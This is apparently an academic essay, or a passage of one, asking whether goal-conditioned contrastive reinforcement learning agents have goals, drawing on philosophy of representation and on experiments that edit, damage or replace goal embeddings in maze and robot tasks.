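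Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise two properties of goals. First, goals control rational behaviour. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up on the day. This distinguishes a goal from a desire, which may not affect what a person does, and from a habit, which may not be rational. Second, goals are compositional: they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury will increase the distance gradually, and one who learns that stretching prevents injuries will start to stretch. Abel and Ho offer the two properties as ideas behind most formal accounts of goals, and say they don't intend them as necessary and sufficient conditions.

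A goal-conditioned agent seems to have the first property to the extent that it chooses actions that lead to the commanded goal. We need experiments to tell whether its representation of one goal can be combined with those of other goals, because adding two embeddings may not produce the embedding of the combined goal. Combining a goal representation with knowledge is less straightforward than the two-network design suggests. When the runner learns about stretching, only her plan changes, not her goal. But when the four-cell corridor got a one-way door, the list of distances that represented cell C changed, although C was still the same destination.

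A vector that mixes a destination with facts about travel may still count as a goal representation. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's representation of its situation depends on which aspects are relevant to its goals, so goals and state representations are interdependent. If human goals and descriptions aren't cleanly separate, it seems unreasonable to require a clean separation in a network.

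### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a behavioural test for whether an animal is pursuing a goal or following a habit, which goes back to work with rats by Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. Finally, they return the lever and count how often the rat presses it, without giving it any food. If the rat presses less than before, it must have connected two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that the food is no longer worth having. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. The experimenters withhold the food because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

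Abel and Ho describe a variant in which the experimenters move the water in a maze. They count it as evidence for a goal representation if a rat with little training stops going to the old location. Moving the water changes where it is rather than how much the rat wants it, so this variant tests a slightly different ability from the original version.

The lever version of the devaluation test is hard to apply to a goal-conditioned agent. A standard contrastive agent has no separate estimate of how much a goal is worth, so there is nothing to devalue. The nearest equivalent would be to command a different goal, and the agent would immediately turn the other way at the fork. But that wouldn't be enough to show that it represents a goal, since a vending machine also delivers a different snack when someone presses a different button. The rat receives no new instruction and has to work out for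 itself that the old outcome has lost its value.

The water version is easier to apply. Suppose the commanded goal is a picture of the water, and during training the water was always at the end of the right-hand passage. Someone then moves it to the left. The critic's occupancies come from the old data, so they still favour turning right, and the agent will probably keep turning right until it has learned from enough new runs. (If the commanded goal is a location, moving the water makes no difference.) In theory, the agent responds immediately to a new goal but slowly to a new layout. This is more flexible than a habit of always turning right, but less flexible than the behaviour of a rat that uses new information immediately.

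### Whether anything inside has to be the goal

All the conditions so far assume that there is something to find inside the agent. Dennett's intentional stance, which the similarity reading draws on, doesn't need this assumption. Someone who adopts the stance treats a system as rational, works out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On this view, the agent at the fork has the goal of reaching g if treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well in a wide range of situations. It doesn't matter whether the goal is stored in one vector or spread across many weights.

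In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call this tradition interpretationism and contrast it with representationalism, which ties beliefs and desires to representations inside the system. They argue that representations are not enough for desires on either approach, because the system also needs stable dispositions to act. So even a perfect goal embedding wouldn't give an agent a desire if its actor ignored the embedding.

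Realists reply to Dennett that two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. One agent might look up its turns in a table covering every junction and goal, while another computes them from embeddings. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would attribute the same goals to both in the maze where they were trained. Yetman points out that such tables don't generalise; a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. The table agent would have no entry for a goal in a new room, whereas Schaul and colleagues' agent did better than chance there.

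A follower of Dennett could accept all this, because the two agents do behave differently when tested on new goals. The stance would therefore work better for one than for the other. Realists need cases in which the inner workings matter even though the behaviour doesn't reveal them. Ward gives the example of a bacterium that whips its tail to escape danger, find food or move towards light. The same movement serves different purposes, but she thinks it would be odd to conclude that the bacterium represents them without knowing how it controls its tail.

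This example is persuasive against the idea that varied purposes are enough for representation. It is less persuasive against Dennett, who could say that the bacterium has very simple goals without saying that it has representations. Yetman's case for representations rests instead on their use in explaining behaviour. One can explain how a squirrel keeps reaching a bird feeder by saying that it represents the feeder as its goal and the surroundings as a space. A purely physical explanation would change each time someone moved the feeder or blocked a branch. That supports using goals to explain the behaviour, although a follower of Dennett uses goals in much the same way.

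The realist question is more useful for changing an agent's goal, because someone who knows only that the agent behaves as if it wanted g doesn't know which part of the agent to change.

### The embedding, the score and the actor

In principle, the goal embedding meets the requirements best. At the fork, the vector (1, 0) made the agent turn right. Suppose the next junction has φ(s,left) = (0.7, 0.1) and φ(s,right) = (0.3, 0.9). The scores are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, so the same vector makes the agent turn left. If both turns bring the agent closer to g, then ψ(g) contributes to one outcome through different behaviours, as Ward requires. The embedding can also be wrong, since the network might map a picture of the kitchen to the vector for the cellar.

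Whether the agent uses the embedding depends partly on its architecture. An agent with a few discrete actions can compute the scores at every step, so it uses ψ(g) in every choice. In Park and colleagues' method, the policy receives the goal embedding as an input. But in many agents with continuous actions, the actor receives the commanded goal directly, and the critic evaluates its actions only during training. Deleting ψ(g) from such an agent after training would not change its behaviour. The embedding would have helped to produce that behaviour without being a goal that the trained agent holds.

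The score easily meets Harding's misrepresentation criterion because the occupancies determine its correct value, but it fails Ward's condition because a high score for turning right can only favour turning right. The score is therefore an estimate that the agent acts on or, for those who find the category useful, a pushmi-pullyu representation.

The actor is a mechanism, not a state, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is true, false or satisfied. It turns goals into actions, which is how a goal embedding could acquire a directive role. But the actor also has internal states. If it receives the commanded goal directly, the vectors in its hidden layers may encode the goal in a form nobody designed, and they could meet all the conditions that ψ(g) meets in other agents.

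Several of these verdicts need experiments because they don't follow from the definition of a dot product. The wiring shows whether ψ(g) can affect the agent's choices, but not how much it does, and an input might have little effect on a network's output. Harding proposes removing the information about a property from a vector while leaving the rest of the vector alone, and separately changing the vector so that it indicates a different property. If ψ(g) represents the goal, removing the goal information should leave the agent without a destination, and changing it to indicate a different goal should send the agent somewhere else. Ward's specificity condition also requires that small changes to ψ(g) lead to small changes in where the agent ends up.

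Some experiments vary what an agent sees without changing its internals. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard shapes that moved like worms, which suggests that the frogs relied on shape and movement rather than other features of worms. Similarly, if the agent learned only from yellow cheese, someone could put white cheese in one passage and a yellow brick in the other and see which way the agent goes.

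## Does the agent pursue the goal or copy past successes?

An agent whose actor maximises the critic's score does more than copy its past successes, because it can choose a better action that it has rarely taken over a common one. But the score is an average over past behaviour, which can lead the agent to the wrong action. How well the agent combines parts of different runs, or reaches goals further away than any in its training, depends heavily on the design.

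### Copying the way to the goal

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from relabelled runs, and it needs no critic. It takes the runs that passed through a state g and trains a policy to repeat the actions that preceded g. When commanded to reach g, the agent does what it did in the runs that reached g, even if it had been given a different goal in those runs.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out which policy this produces if the training goes perfectly:

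π(a|s,g) ∝ Q_g(s,a) · β(a|s)

Here Q_g(s,a) is the occupancy of g after the action, as before, and β(a|s) is how often the agent took that action in that state, whatever its commanded goal was. The clone therefore favours actions that tend to lead to g, but also actions the agent often took regardless of its goal.

In the earlier worked example, g had an occupancy of 0.20 after action a and 0.05 after action b. Suppose the agent chose b on 90% of its past visits. The products are 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 for a and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for b, so the clone chooses b 69% of the time. An actor that maximises the contrastive score always chooses a, because β doesn't appear in that score. (The agent must still have tried a often enough for the critic to learn where it leads.)

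Cloning usually improves on past behaviour when there is only one goal. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of the successful runs never lowers the success rate if the data come from one fixed policy and success has one definition. But it may hardly raise it. In his example, one lever pays off 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the agent has been pulling each half the time. The better lever produced 50.5% of the agent's successes, so the clone pulls it 50.5% of the time, and the success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. An actor that maximised an accurate score would always pull the better lever and succeed 50.5% of the time.

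Many agents with critics, however, don't always choose the highest-scoring action. If an agent samples its actions in proportion to exp(score/τ), then in this example the temperature τ determines whether it copies or pursues the goal. At τ = 1 it would pull the better lever 50.5% of the time, exactly like the clone. At τ = 0.01 it would do so 88% of the time.

With several goals, cloning can make the agent worse, because the new policy for each goal starts from β, the average of the agent's behaviour under all of them. Eysenbach and colleagues give a two-goal example where one round of cloning lowers the reward by 13%, and they prove that further rounds can keep making the agent worse. In a small navigation task, they commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. Cloning failed to learn a good route to the rarer goal because most of the actions in the average led to the common one.

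They fix this by training a second policy that imitates the agent's actions regardless of the goal, then dividing the cloned probabilities by that policy's probabilities. The ratio is proportional to Q_g, and they use it to adjust the agent's previous policy for g. With this change, the agent learned near-optimal routes to both goals. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3%, but it was 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. Cloning can evidently look like goal pursuit when the training data are well balanced.

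### The junction

Leaving out β doesn't fully remove the influence of past behavior, because the critic's Q_g still pools what the agent did after the action under every commanded goal.

Suppose action a leads to a junction where one exit goes to g. A policy aiming at g would take that exit every time, but the agent that gathered the data largely ignored its commands and reached g from there only 10% of the time. Action b leads to an open area where g is hard to find, and both policies would reach it 20% of the time. If we treat these chances as occupancies, b scores higher than a by log 2, or about 0.69. The agent therefore chooses b and succeeds 20% of the time, although it could succeed every time by choosing a and then taking the exit to g.

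The critic correctly estimates that the agent reached g only 10% of the time after action a. But this estimate describes the agent's past behaviour, so it is the wrong quantity to use if the agent is about to behave differently. The agent is like a driver who avoids the motorway because she used to miss the exit, even though she now knows which exit to take.

At the junction, the exit to g scores far above the others, so the actor learns to take it when g is the commanded goal. The mistake occurs one step earlier, where the agent's choice depends on how it used to behave at the junction.

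### Correcting the score with new data

The standard remedy is policy improvement, which means changing the policy to take actions with higher Q-values under the old policy. If those values are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Repeating this step, with Q-values worked out for each new policy, leads to the best policy. A contrastive agent learns the new values by collecting new runs.

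Say g is the commanded goal in a quarter of the new runs. At temperature 1 the agent takes action a in a third of these, and suppose it takes a in half of the runs with other goals. Then about 18% of the runs that go through the junction are aiming at g. These now always succeed, while the others still reach g 10% of the time. The pooled occupancy after a is therefore 0.26, which beats the 0.20 for b. In the next round, the agent takes a in 57% of its runs to g, and the pooled occupancy rises to 0.35. (Old runs left in the data would slow this down.)

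If the agent had always picked the action with the highest score, it would have chosen b whenever someone commanded g. It would never have passed through the junction while aiming for g, so the occupancy after a would have stayed at 0.10. The correction therefore works only if the agent sometimes tries actions with lower scores.

In their paper on contrastive learning, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a version of their method achieves approximate policy improvement. The proof requires an extra step that filters the training examples. For each stretch of a run, the filter computes the ratio between the probability that the agent would produce it given the commanded goal and the probability that the agent would produce it if commanded to reach the state it actually reached. The filter discards the stretch if this ratio differs from 1 by more than a tolerance ε.

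For example, an agent sent to the cellar might take the exit to g by accident with probability 0.1, while an agent sent to g would have taken it with probability 1. The ratio is 0.1, so the filter discards this stretch unless ε is at least 0.9. The critic then learns about g mainly from runs in which the agent behaved much as it would have if sent to g.

The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and an optimal critic. Under these conditions, one round of training lowers the policy's return for each goal by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This guarantee is weak because the return is an occupancy and can't exceed 1. When γ is 0.99, the permitted loss is 198ε, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.005. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that the filter could hurt performance and left it out of their main experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agents people train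 in practice.

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets only one round of improvement. It can learn which exit to take at the junction, but it will keep choosing b, because the data will never contain a run by the improved actor.

Temporal-difference learning can avoid this problem. It estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which it can estimate from what the current policy would do there. Once the agent has learned the right exit, the value of the junction goes up, and so does the value of a, without any new runs. C-learning, an earlier method, trains a contrastive critic this way. The critic estimates how likely a policy aiming at a goal is to be at that goal, which is what the agent at the junction needs. In the comparison by Eysenbach and colleagues, C-learning did better than the simpler contrastive method on three tasks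 and worse on others.

Even one round of improvement can help. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an actor on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, using a weighted sum of the contrastive score and a cloning term as the objective. With all the weight on the cloning term, the method is goal-conditioned cloning, which scored 32.4 and 36.9 out of 100 on two datasets from the largest maze. Their agent, with five critics, scored 48.6 and 54.1. The cloning results come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation could explain some of the gap, but the contrastive agent scored higher on all six datasets.

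### Joining parts of different runs

Suppose some runs in the data go from the hall to the kitchen and others from the kitchen to the garden, but none go from the hall to the garden. An agent that reaches the garden from the hall has stitched the two kinds of run together, because it had no successful run to copy.

A contrastive critic that fit these data perfectly would not help the agent reach the garden from the hall. The garden never follows the hall within a run, so its occupancy from the hall is zero and its score is minus infinity. If a contrastive agent does stitch runs together, its networks must be generalising beyond the data, perhaps by giving similar embeddings to states that lead to similar places.

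*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid world where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down in target positions. The agents had no separate actor and sampled actions from the critic's scores, so the results concern the critic. In one experiment on a 6 by 6 grid, the agents trained on moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. The test was to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which is possible by combining two moves learned in training.

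With a single box, DQN, a temporal-difference method, succeeded almost every time. The contrastive agent did much worse on the diagonal task than on its training tasks. With more boxes, only DQN still succeeded at all on the diagonal task, and with four boxes it failed every time too. One reason was that agents sometimes carried a box towards the far quarter before moving the others, which produced an arrangement they had never seen.

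The contrastive agent did much better in another test, where some boxes were already in place during training but none were at the start of the test. It performed well with four boxes after only needing to move three in training. In a version with three boxes, a much larger critic further narrowed the gap between training and test. A quasimetric critic widened it, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute to every trip in this grid taking equally long in both directions.

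This test seems easier to pass without much stitching. An agent that has learned to pick up whichever box is out of place can carry on until none are left. The diagonal task is closer to getting from the hall to the garden, and the contrastive critic did badly on it even though the agent could practise for 500 million steps. Learning from recordings should be harder still, since the agent can't collect the experience that is missing. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes stitching among the challenges in its 85 datasets of this kind.

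### Goals further away than any in training

An agent might also learn to reach nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, connect the ability to reach those distant goals to a property they call planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action when given goal g as when given a waypoint on the best route to g. If the kitchen is on the best route from the hall to the garden, and an agent in the hall makes the same move for either goal, its skill at reaching the kitchen helps it reach the garden.

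If an agent picks its actions using a quasimetric, and acts optimally for every pair of states closer together than some distance c, then it provably acts optimally for every pair. In the proof, a goal up to 2c away has a waypoint the agent can already reach, so the agent can reach all goals within 2c, and therefore all goals within 4c, and so on. The theorem requires the agent to act optimally over short distances everywhere, so it doesn't cover places the agent has never seen. Planning invariance isn't enough on its own, because even a policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant, since it ignores the goal.

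Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. After training on short trips in a simple navigation task, contrastive agents that used an ordinary distance had an η of about 0.5, while one that used a quasimetric had an η of about 0.8. If η stayed constant, an agent that always reached nearby goals would reach goals eight times as far away 12.5% of the time with an η of 0.5, and 51% of the time with an η of 0.8.

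They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away, and no method generalised perfectly to longer distances. In a winding maze and with a humanoid robot, where the tests went up to 50 metres, the quasimetric agent again generalised better than the standard contrastive one.

### Competence and having a goal

An agent that passes these tests is doing more than replaying a recorded route to g. It also partly meets Ward's condition, because the same goal embedding leads it to g along routes it has never taken from start to finish.

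But a larger critic improved the results in the box world, and a quasimetric improved them in the navigation tasks. Both changes help estimate more accurately how places are connected. Wider layers in the critic seem a poor reason to say that an agent has more of a goal.

Failure is also ambiguous evidence about whether an agent pursues its goal. The agent at the junction chooses b because of an estimate that no longer applies to it. If someone corrected the estimate without changing the goal, it would choose a, as something pursuing g should. The clone at the levers has learned probabilities that favour the better lever, yet it pulls the worse one 49.5% of the time, and more data from the same source wouldn't change that. This is much stronger evidence against pursuit than the mistake at the junction, because the clone fails to act on information it has. Even so, a clone with several goals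 does change its behaviour when someone commands a different one.

Success rates can also be low for reasons that have little to do with goals. In recent tests by Swaminathan and colleagues, a standard contrastive agent's average success rate on nine simulated tasks ranged from 0% for a humanoid in a U-shaped maze to 45.6% for a robot that had to push a block out of its way. On a task where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, the agent succeeded 4.4% of the time. Its success rate rose to 74.2% when the actor received the goal's direction and distance in embedding space instead of its coordinates. The commanded goals and the critic's training objective were the same, and enlarging the original actor raised success to only 4.7%. The original agent therefore seems to have done poorly because its actor had trouble using the coordinates.

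These success rates count an episode as a success as soon as the agent, or the object it is moving, enters the goal region. On a harder version of the pushing task, the agent with the new input succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a variant that also practised on intermediate targets. But after first reaching the goal region, the cylinder was there for only 39% of the remaining steps with the first agent, compared with 66% with the variant. Training rewarded occupancy, which includes staying at the goal, so time spent there is a better measure than success rate of how well an agent pursues what it was rewarded for.

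## Does the similarity drive what the agent does?

The similarity between states and the goal strongly affects where a contrastive agent goes while it is learning. When researchers gave an ordinary patch of a maze the same embedding as the goal, the agent kept going there, and when they gave a room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided it. But another team gave its agents much worse goal codes, even random ones, and most of the agents did about as well as before. These results are compatible because the first experiments changed embeddings that the critic was using, whereas the second team trained a new agent to read each code.

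### One goal and no rewards

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, trained contrastive agents on the same difficult goal in every run, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. In one task, a robot arm received a single observation of a block in its target position. It learned to move its gripper, then to push the block, and then to pick it up and put it down, all before the block had ever reached the target position. Liu and colleagues admitted that the method looked like a terrible way to explore and that they had no clear theory of why it worked.

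The formula for the optimal score doesn't explain what the agent does before it first reaches the goal. The formula is the logarithm of p(g|s,a)/p(g), and until then both probabilities are zero in the agent's data, so the ratio is undefined. The critic still computes a score because its network can turn any state into a vector, and the actor learns to maximise that score.

Bastankhah and colleagues worked out what such an agent is maximising. Their answer uses the ψ-similarity, ψ(s)·ψ(g), which compares the embedding of a state with the embedding of the goal and doesn't involve an action. They assume that training aligns each state-action embedding with the states that follow:

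φ(s,a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

Here s_f is a later state, with nearer times more likely, as in the discounted occupancy, and E stands for the average. The assumption is plausible because contrastive training pulls φ(s,a) towards the embeddings of states that came later in the same run. Taking the dot product of both sides with ψ(g), and writing out the average over future times, gives

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) · E[ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …]

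where s₀ is the current state, s₁ the next one, and so on. The expression in brackets is a return, with the ψ-similarity of each state as the reward. An actor that maximises the similarity score therefore also maximises the discounted total of ψ-similarity along its way, although nobody programmed that reward.

The agent's embeddings all have length 1, so the ψ-similarity is 1 at the goal and lower wherever an embedding points in a different direction. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is in a place where the similarity is 0.5. Staying there scores 0.5. If the agent instead spends 10 steps crossing an area where the similarity is 0.2 to reach a region where it is 0.9, and stays there, the score is 0.096 × 0.2 + 0.904 × 0.9 = 0.83. The agent should therefore make the trip even if the goal is elsewhere, because this reward depends only on the embeddings.

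### How realistic the alignment assumption is

Bastankhah and colleagues describe two situations that support the assumption. In the first, no two runs share any states, and they prove that training then makes the embeddings along each run identical. In the second, the critic is optimal and its embeddings are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The average future embedding then points in the same direction as φ(s,a) but is much shorter, about 1/64 as long if the embeddings have 64 entries. The theorem still holds, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which action scores highest.

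Neither situation is realistic in a maze. Runs through the same corridor share states, and a critic whose embeddings have length 1 usually can't be optimal. Its scores lie between −1 and 1, so the scores of two actions differ by at most 2, and the critic can't represent one action making the goal more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as another. Like the occupancy at the junction, the total also covers the states that followed in past runs, not those an improved policy would reach. It therefore makes sense to treat the theorem as a prediction to test, namely that the agent will go to places with high ψ-similarity and avoid places with low ψ-similarity, wherever the goal actually is.

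### How exploring changes the similarity

At the start of training, all the embeddings are nearly the same, so every state has a high ψ-similarity and the agent has little reason to go anywhere in particular. But a second theorem shows that, until the agent finds the goal, training lowers the ψ-similarity of the states it has visited towards zero.

This happens because a component that all the embeddings share doesn't help the critic tell them apart. Suppose every embedding has a component of 0.8 in the direction of ψ(g), and the rest of it is random. Two unrelated embeddings have a dot product of about 0.64, and two identical ones have a dot product of 1. Without the shared component, the dot product of unrelated embeddings would drop to about 0 while that of identical ones stayed at 1, so the critic could distinguish real futures from random ones more easily. The proof assumes that all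 the visited states start with the same ψ-similarity and that ψ(g) stays fixed.

Places the agent has explored therefore become less attractive than places it hasn't. Once the agent reaches the goal, training treats the goal as a real future of the states along the way and pulls their embeddings towards ψ(g). Bastankhah and colleagues couldn't prove that this creates a trail of high ψ-similarity from the start to the goal, but they observed one in their experiments. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, the states the agent visited most tended to have low ψ-similarity shortly before it first solved the puzzle and high ψ-similarity afterwards.

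The agent's behaviour affects the similarity and is also affected by it. When Bastankhah and colleagues forced an agent to keep moving in one compass direction, the ψ-similarity fell along its path. A correlation between the two would therefore be weak evidence that the similarity drives the agent's behaviour. The researchers also changed the similarity directly.

### Editing the embeddings of places

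These experiments used a maze with four rooms. In one experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues fixed the embeddings of all the states in a patch of the top-right room at ψ(g). The walls, the commanded goal and its position stayed the same. The agent visited that room much more than an agent without the edit. Even in runs where it reached the real goal, it often detoured into the patch.

The edit works through the critic. When a run passes through the patch, training treats the patch's states as actual futures of the earlier steps and pulls those steps' embeddings φ(s,a) towards the patch's embedding, which is now ψ(g). Actions that lead to the patch then score highly for the goal, and the actor learns to choose them.

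In another experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues gave every state in one room the embedding −ψ(g), so each state's ψ-similarity to the goal was −1, the lowest possible value. The agent avoided that room during training and in test runs, and found other routes to the goal. They suggest that designers could use such edits to keep agents out of unsafe areas.

The researchers also ran a test without editing the embeddings. At several points during training, they placed the agent closer to the goal than its usual starting position. It headed for the nearest region with high ψ-similarity, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. This fits the theorem, but the agent had trained from its usual starting position and may have been partly following routes it learned there. The patch experiment is stronger evidence because the edit was the only difference between the two agents.

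### Searching for a goal that doesn't exist

To test whether neural networks caused this behaviour, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version of the agent without any. It stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state in a table, and it can determine which state each action leads to. It chooses randomly among those next states, with higher probability for those with higher ψ-similarity. Unlike the usual agent, it uses the ψ-similarity at every step.

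When ψ(g) was replaced with a random vector that didn't correspond to any place in the maze, the agent still explored the whole maze. It started in the bottom-left room, whose embeddings were the first to move away from the random vector, and reached the top-right room last. Eventually the ψ-similarity was close to zero everywhere, and the agent wandered at random.

In a variation, two small patches started with a ψ-similarity of zero while the rest of the maze started high. The agent stayed out of the patches, although it had never visited them and had no other information about them. An agent that pursued a new random vector in every run entered the patches, but it often got stuck in small regions where the ψ-similarity hadn't fallen as far as elsewhere.

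The vector for an imaginary goal can guide a search even though the goal has no location or occupancy for the vector to describe. This supports the idea that ψ(g) has a directive role in this agent. But the search also depends on the critic, which has to keep lowering the ψ-similarity of explored states. The search ends when all the states are equally dissimilar to the vector.

The embeddings matter as well as the similarities between them. In another version, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a lookup table that stored a separate number for each state-goal pair, trained with the same objective. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. This is probably because training changes the numbers for a goal only when that goal appears in the data. So until the agent has reached the goal, visiting a state does nothing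 to rule that state out. With embeddings, each visit can move the state's embedding, which changes its similarity to every goal at once.

An agent that keeps leaving explored places might just be seeking novelty. To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues added a coordinate to the state that changed randomly at every step while the agent was in one of the rooms, which gave that room a huge supply of new states. An agent with an explicit novelty bonus covered 91% of the enlarged state space, and the single-goal agent covered 36%. Without the random coordinate, the single-goal agent had covered slightly more than the novelty-bonus agent (90% against 82%). So the single-goal agent isn't simply attracted to whatever is new. Its neural network probably helps by giving similar embeddings to states that differ only in the random coordinate.

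They also gave the agent without neural networks two goals at once. They added the two goal embeddings, scaled the sum to length 1, and trained the agent with the result in place of ψ(g). The agent reached each goal about equally often and visited both in many runs. When they commanded only one of the goals, its path didn't pass the other. This is some evidence for a simple kind of the compositionality that Abel and Ho expect of goals. Adding the embeddings amounts to adding two rewards, because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. A fixed sum can't express a goal such as visiting one place before the other.

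### Replacing the goal code

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much better an agent would act if it had a perfect goal representation. They used the list of temporal distances that Park and colleagues had proposed, measured from up to 256 landmark states. In a maze with known walls, a computer can calculate these distances exactly by searching outwards from each landmark. Sakib and colleagues gave some agents the exact list and others a learned approximation, and trained them all on recorded runs.

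GCIVL, one of the two algorithms, estimates the value of each state for each goal, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. Agents trained with it succeeded 48% of the time with exact lists and 51% with learned ones, averaged over five maze tasks.

There are some exceptions to the averages. Sakib and colleagues made nine comparisons, five with GCIVL and four with a contrastive algorithm, and found no clear difference in six. With GCIVL, the exact list raised a humanoid robot's success rate by 6.4 percentage points. For a simple point-shaped robot in a medium-sized maze, the exact list raised success by 19.5 points with the contrastive algorithm but lowered it by 8.2 points with GCIVL.

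Next, they damaged the exact list by adding random noise to the longest distances. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the most severe damage left the order of nearby goals almost intact but tended to reverse the order of distant ones, whose rank correlation fell from 1.00 to −0.41. Success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and by 5.1 points with the contrastive algorithm, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the damage was harmless, because several of the confidence intervals included drops larger than the five-point tolerance they had set.

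They then replaced the distances with a list of random numbers for each cell of the maze, which identified the cell but had nothing to do with how far away it was. In the large maze, GCIVL succeeded 31.9% of the time with the random list, 30.0% with the exact one and 32.2% with the learned one.

The clearest sign of harm came from the point-shaped robot in a large maze with the contrastive algorithm. It succeeded 43.0% of the time with the exact list and between 14.7% and 31.5% with damaged ones. But results with the exact list varied widely between training runs, and each level of damage had only two runs, so Sakib and colleagues don't draw a conclusion from them.

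### The agent's own position

The random numbers helped the agent much more as information about its own location than as a goal code. Success with GCIVL in the large maze was 39.6 points higher when Sakib and colleagues added the random list to the agent's observation of its own state instead of using it as the goal code. Adding the exact distances to the observation also helped, but somewhat less. The distances change only gradually from one cell to the next, which probably makes neighbouring cells harder for the network to tell apart.

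Both of these lists require a map of the maze. As an alternative without a map, Sakib and colleagues added sines and cosines of random combinations of the robot's two coordinates to its observation. This raised GCIVL's success rate from 32% to 84% in the large maze and roughly doubled it for the humanoid robot in a medium-sized maze. It didn't help the point-shaped robot, whose observation already consists mostly of its position, and it didn't help on tasks with a robot arm.

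The goal code still made some difference. An agent with position features succeeded 71% of the time with the plain goal, and about 13 points more often with the learned list. Exact distances also became useful when Sakib and colleagues switched to combining the state and goal through cross-attention, which lets the current state determine which landmarks the network uses. Adding cross-attention to both the policy and the value function raised success from 30% to 63% with the exact list, but only from 32% to 36% with the learned one. Even then, the network mostly used landmarks near the goal rather than those that would reveal the shortest route.

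### Why both results can be true

Sakib and colleagues conclude that their agents get little from the goal code beyond which goal it is. This is a reasonable reading of the result with random numbers, but in a fixed maze an agent doesn't need much more. Once a network can tell which cell the goal is in, it can learn from the recordings how to get there. In the large maze, Sakib and colleagues found that a small network given the goal as just two coordinates could predict temporal distances almost perfectly.

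The experiment also trained a new agent for every code. In the contrastive algorithm, the code is only an input to the critic, which passes it through further trained layers before taking the dot product. A new critic can therefore learn a good ψ(g) from a bad code, so the experiment may have damaged the critic's input without making its similarity scores less accurate.

Bastankhah and colleagues changed that network's output vectors. The changed embeddings went straight into the dot products the critic was learning from, with no later layers to undo the change. A critic that learns with changed embeddings can adjust to them, whereas changing the embeddings after training will cause some errors.

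The study by Sakib and colleagues therefore shows that a policy can often succeed in these mazes without the code's geometry, provided it can learn to read the code. It doesn't show that the policy ignores the goal. With the most severely damaged list, the contrastive agent still succeeded about 76% of the time over five goals in the large maze, which would be very unlikely if it had behaved the same way for all of them.

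The patch and the negated room show that the similarity shapes what an agent learns, so the agent uses the information in its embeddings during training. In the continuous version of the maze, they leave open whether the trained agent still uses the similarity to choose actions. A separate actor network chooses those actions, and it learned to do so with the edits in place. Such an actor receives the commanded goal directly and works without the critic after training, so the edits could affect it only through what it had learned.

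### Changing the embedding after training

Swaminathan and colleagues intervened on trained agents, using their variant in which the actor receives the direction and distance to the goal in embedding space. They froze the networks and reversed the direction, keeping the distance and starting conditions the same. In a U-shaped maze, this lowered the success rate of a robot that could drive forwards and turn but not move sideways from 45.8% to 0.2%. Replacing the direction with a perpendicular one, with zeros or with the direction to a different goal also lowered its success substantially. In a task where a robot pushes a puck to a target, reversing the direction lowered success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often.

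This is good evidence that the trained actor depends on the direction, but failing to reach one goal doesn't show that the actor was pursuing another. It may have failed only because the reversed direction was unlike any input it received in training. A more informative test in the same paper replaced the final goal with the midpoint of a shortest route to it. The actor's output mostly pointed the same way as before, with an average cosine of 0.79 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). For a point equally far from the start but off the route, the average was −0.07.

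We could command a goal g, replace ψ(g) with the embedding ψ(h) of another goal h, and see whether the frozen agent goes to h, but success would not show that the similarity drives its behavior. If the agent receives goal information only through ψ(g), the swap is the same as commanding h. An actor that had learned to treat embeddings as labels would also pass, and the agents that learned from random codes must have done something like this.

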